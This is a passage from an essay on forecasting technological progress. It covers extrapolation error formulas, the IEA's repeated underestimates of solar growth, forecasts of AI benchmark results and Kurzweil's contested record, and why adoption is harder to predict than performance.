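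Let K be the standard deviation of the shocks, which is their typical size. A forecast τ years ahead goes wrong for two reasons. The variances of independent shocks add up, so τ years of shocks contribute τK². The estimate of μ is also uncertain, with a variance of K²/m. Any error in it repeats every year, so after τ years it is τ times as large and its variance is τ² times as large. The expected squared error is therefore

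K²(τ + τ²/m)

With ten years of data, this is 1.1K² one year ahead, 20K² ten years ahead and 120K² thirty years ahead. The shocks and the uncertainty about the trend contribute equally when the forecast extends as many years ahead as there are years of data. Beyond that point, the uncertainty about the trend contributes more.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on more than 6,000 hindcasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead. Errors grew with time as predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the formula implies, because a shock in one direction tends to be followed by another in the same direction. Beyond about 11 years, actual progress was also slightly slower than forecast. These results may overstate how well extrapolation works, because Farmer and Lafond left out 13 technologies that showed no significant improvement over their whole record, including nuclear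 power, whose costs rose. A forecaster halfway through the record would not have known which technologies to leave out.

Their main example is solar panels, which they compare with an imaginary rival that cost a third as much in 2013 and gets no cheaper on average. Suppose that the rival's price does not change at all, like the fixed human level in the convergence argument. The logarithm of the solar price had been falling by 0.10 a year, so the crossing formula gives

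ln(3)/0.10 = 11 years

or 2024. Farmer and Lafond estimated K at 0.15 from 33 years of data. The typical error after 11 years is then

0.15 × √(11 + 11²/33) = 0.57

in logarithms, which is a factor of about 1.8 in price. Solar is therefore as likely as not to be cheaper by 2024. Its chance of being cheaper reaches 10% after about 6 years and 90% only after about 23, so the single date of 2024 becomes a range from 2019 to 2036. With the larger errors that Farmer and Lafond observed, the range runs from 2018 to about 2045. It stretches further on the late side because the error keeps growing during the wait.

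Solar prices had fluctuated a lot compared with how fast they were falling. Transistor costs fell by about 39% a year (0.50 in natural logarithms), and the standard deviation of the yearly changes, K, was only 0.24 on the same scale. If transistors had to become a hundred times cheaper to match a rival, the expected wait would be 9.2 years, with a range of about 7 to 13 years using the larger errors. A predicted crossing date is much more reliable when the machine improves quickly and steadily, even if the gap is large.

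### Solar forecasts that kept levelling off

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, made the opposite mistake for years by underestimating solar growth. Its annual outlooks from 2002 to 2010 projected that the world would add 1 to 5 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2015, according to Unearthed's *Why does the IEA keep getting renewables wrong?* (2017). The actual figure was 50 gigawatts. Unearthed belongs to the campaign group Greenpeace, but later figures show the same pattern. The main scenario in the 2018 outlook showed yearly additions declining steadily until 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). The world added 593 gigawatts in 2024, according to a later pv magazine article. Additions had therefore grown by about 32% a year since 2015.

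In *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey describes how the agency kept repeating the error. Each year it raised the starting point to match the latest installations, then projected that installations would stay at about that level.

Commercial forecasters did little better. In 2019 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie expected yearly solar additions to peak at 120 to 125 gigawatts through 2024, but they reached about 135 gigawatts in 2020, according to PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions*. The review *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) describes a 2021 comparison of expert and statistical forecasts for six energy technologies, in which every method tended to underestimate how fast costs would fall.

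The IEA replies that its scenarios show where existing policies would lead and are not forecasts. This is a fair defence of any single outlook, since governments did later adopt new policies. But the outlooks erred in the same direction for more than 15 years, and the defence is weaker for the whole series because by then the agency could have expected policies to keep changing. It also doesn't cover the agency's separate reports on renewable energy, which do make forecasts. Carbon Brief's *IEA’s renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after ‘largest ever’ revision* found that the IEA raised its forecast for the growth of renewable power by 76% between 2020 and 2022. The IEA attributed the last increase in that period to the energy crisis and the policies that followed it.

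Extending the exponential would also have given a poor forecast. Farmer and Lafond noted that a simple extrapolation put solar at 20% of the world's energy by 2027. In 2024 it supplied about 7% of the world's electricity, and electricity is only about a fifth of the energy people use. They had warned that production seemed more likely than cost to depart from an exponential. The right forecast lay between the flat line and the exponential.

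### Forecasts about AI

Forecasters have also underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and AI experts how well AI would do by mid-2025 on three benchmarks, which tested mathematics, general knowledge and reading. It also asked them when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, which the experts had given an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across all four questions, the experts had given the actual results an average probability of about 25% and the superforecasters about 10%.

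These four results could be chance, and they are not independent, because better language models helped with all of them. But on the institute's own forecasting test, AI also probably matched the superforecasters earlier than the trend line implied, and the superforecasters had expected to stay ahead even longer. Extending the trend was more accurate there than expert judgement, but it still underestimated progress, as METR's exponential did for the models of early 2026.

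Forecasts about what AI would do outside tests have more often been too optimistic. Companies missed their dates for self-driving cars by years, and hospitals still train radiologists. Some forecasts of measured performance were also too optimistic, such as Simon and Newell's for chess and the time horizons that *AI 2027* gave for the end of 2025.

Ray Kurzweil has extrapolated more trends in computing than almost anyone, and assessments of his record differ widely. According to the futurist Andy Hines, Kurzweil claims that 78% of his predictions were exactly right and 3% were wrong. The programmer Dan Luu graded the predictions of several futurists and put Kurzweil's accuracy at 7%. Luu thinks Kurzweil assumes exponential progress must continue and interprets the facts generously when he checks his predictions.

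The two scores may not cover the same predictions, but the choice of scoring rule alone can turn a hit into a miss. In 1990, Kurzweil gave a forecast of "one or two decades" for chess. If that sets only a latest date, Deep Blue's win in 1997 makes it a hit. Mullins's rule takes a stated range literally, so the computer had to win between 2000 and 2010, and 1997 was too early. Berliner's date of 1998 is a hit under either reading. Specific forecasts leave less for a generous scorer to interpret, so Kurzweil's own figure deserves little weight. Luu's would be more convincing if other graders reached it independently.

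### A few years or several decades

Extrapolation has a good record over a few years. The review *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* describes a test by Zhang and colleagues, who fitted Moore's law to the number of transistors on processors from 1970 to 2014. The transistor counts for the next four years all fell within the range they predicted. This was an easy test, because they had 44 years of data and forecast only four years ahead, but many practical decisions don't require a longer forecast.

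The range of plausible outcomes becomes very wide over decades. Nagy and colleagues used data up to 2009 to forecast that electricity from household solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11. The top of the range is four times the bottom for 2020 and about 27 times the bottom for 2030.

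Long forecasts can be more reliable than short ones about the direction of change. By Farmer and Lafond's method, the chance that solar panels will be cheaper than today is about 81% after three years and 97% after thirty, because a steady trend eventually outweighs random shocks. But the typical error in the predicted date of reaching a given price grows from about 3 years to about 15. It is therefore safer to predict that a machine will someday pass a fixed level than to predict the year. The 97% figure assumes that the trend has no ceiling, so the same formula could not have predicted that aircraft speeds would stop rising. Farmer and Lafond's main tests also stopped at 20 years.

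### Predicting performance and predicting use

Forecasters are usually better at predicting what a technology will be able to do than what people will do with it. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared predictions by Americans with what later happened. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true, and predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. Technical expertise improved accuracy only a little.

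Kahn and Wiener's book forecast automated grocery stores. Kay notes that these had become technically feasible by 1998, but people did not want them. Kott and Perconti would have scored the forecast as a success, since they required only that a working system exist. Their average of 0.76 is therefore evidence that forecasters can predict what engineers will build, but little evidence that they can predict what armies or shoppers will choose to use.

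Cost is a better guide to adoption than technical performance, because buyers compare prices. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* finds that MIT's magazine *Technology Review* made poor forecasts when it picked breakthrough technologies. It suggests that the magazine paid too much attention to new science, and that forecasters should watch for components that improve rapidly for decades, as computer chips did. But even a correct cost forecast doesn't show how quickly people will adopt a technology. Solar panels kept getting cheaper, as the trend implied, but forecasts of how many panels people would install were wrong by a factor of ten or more.
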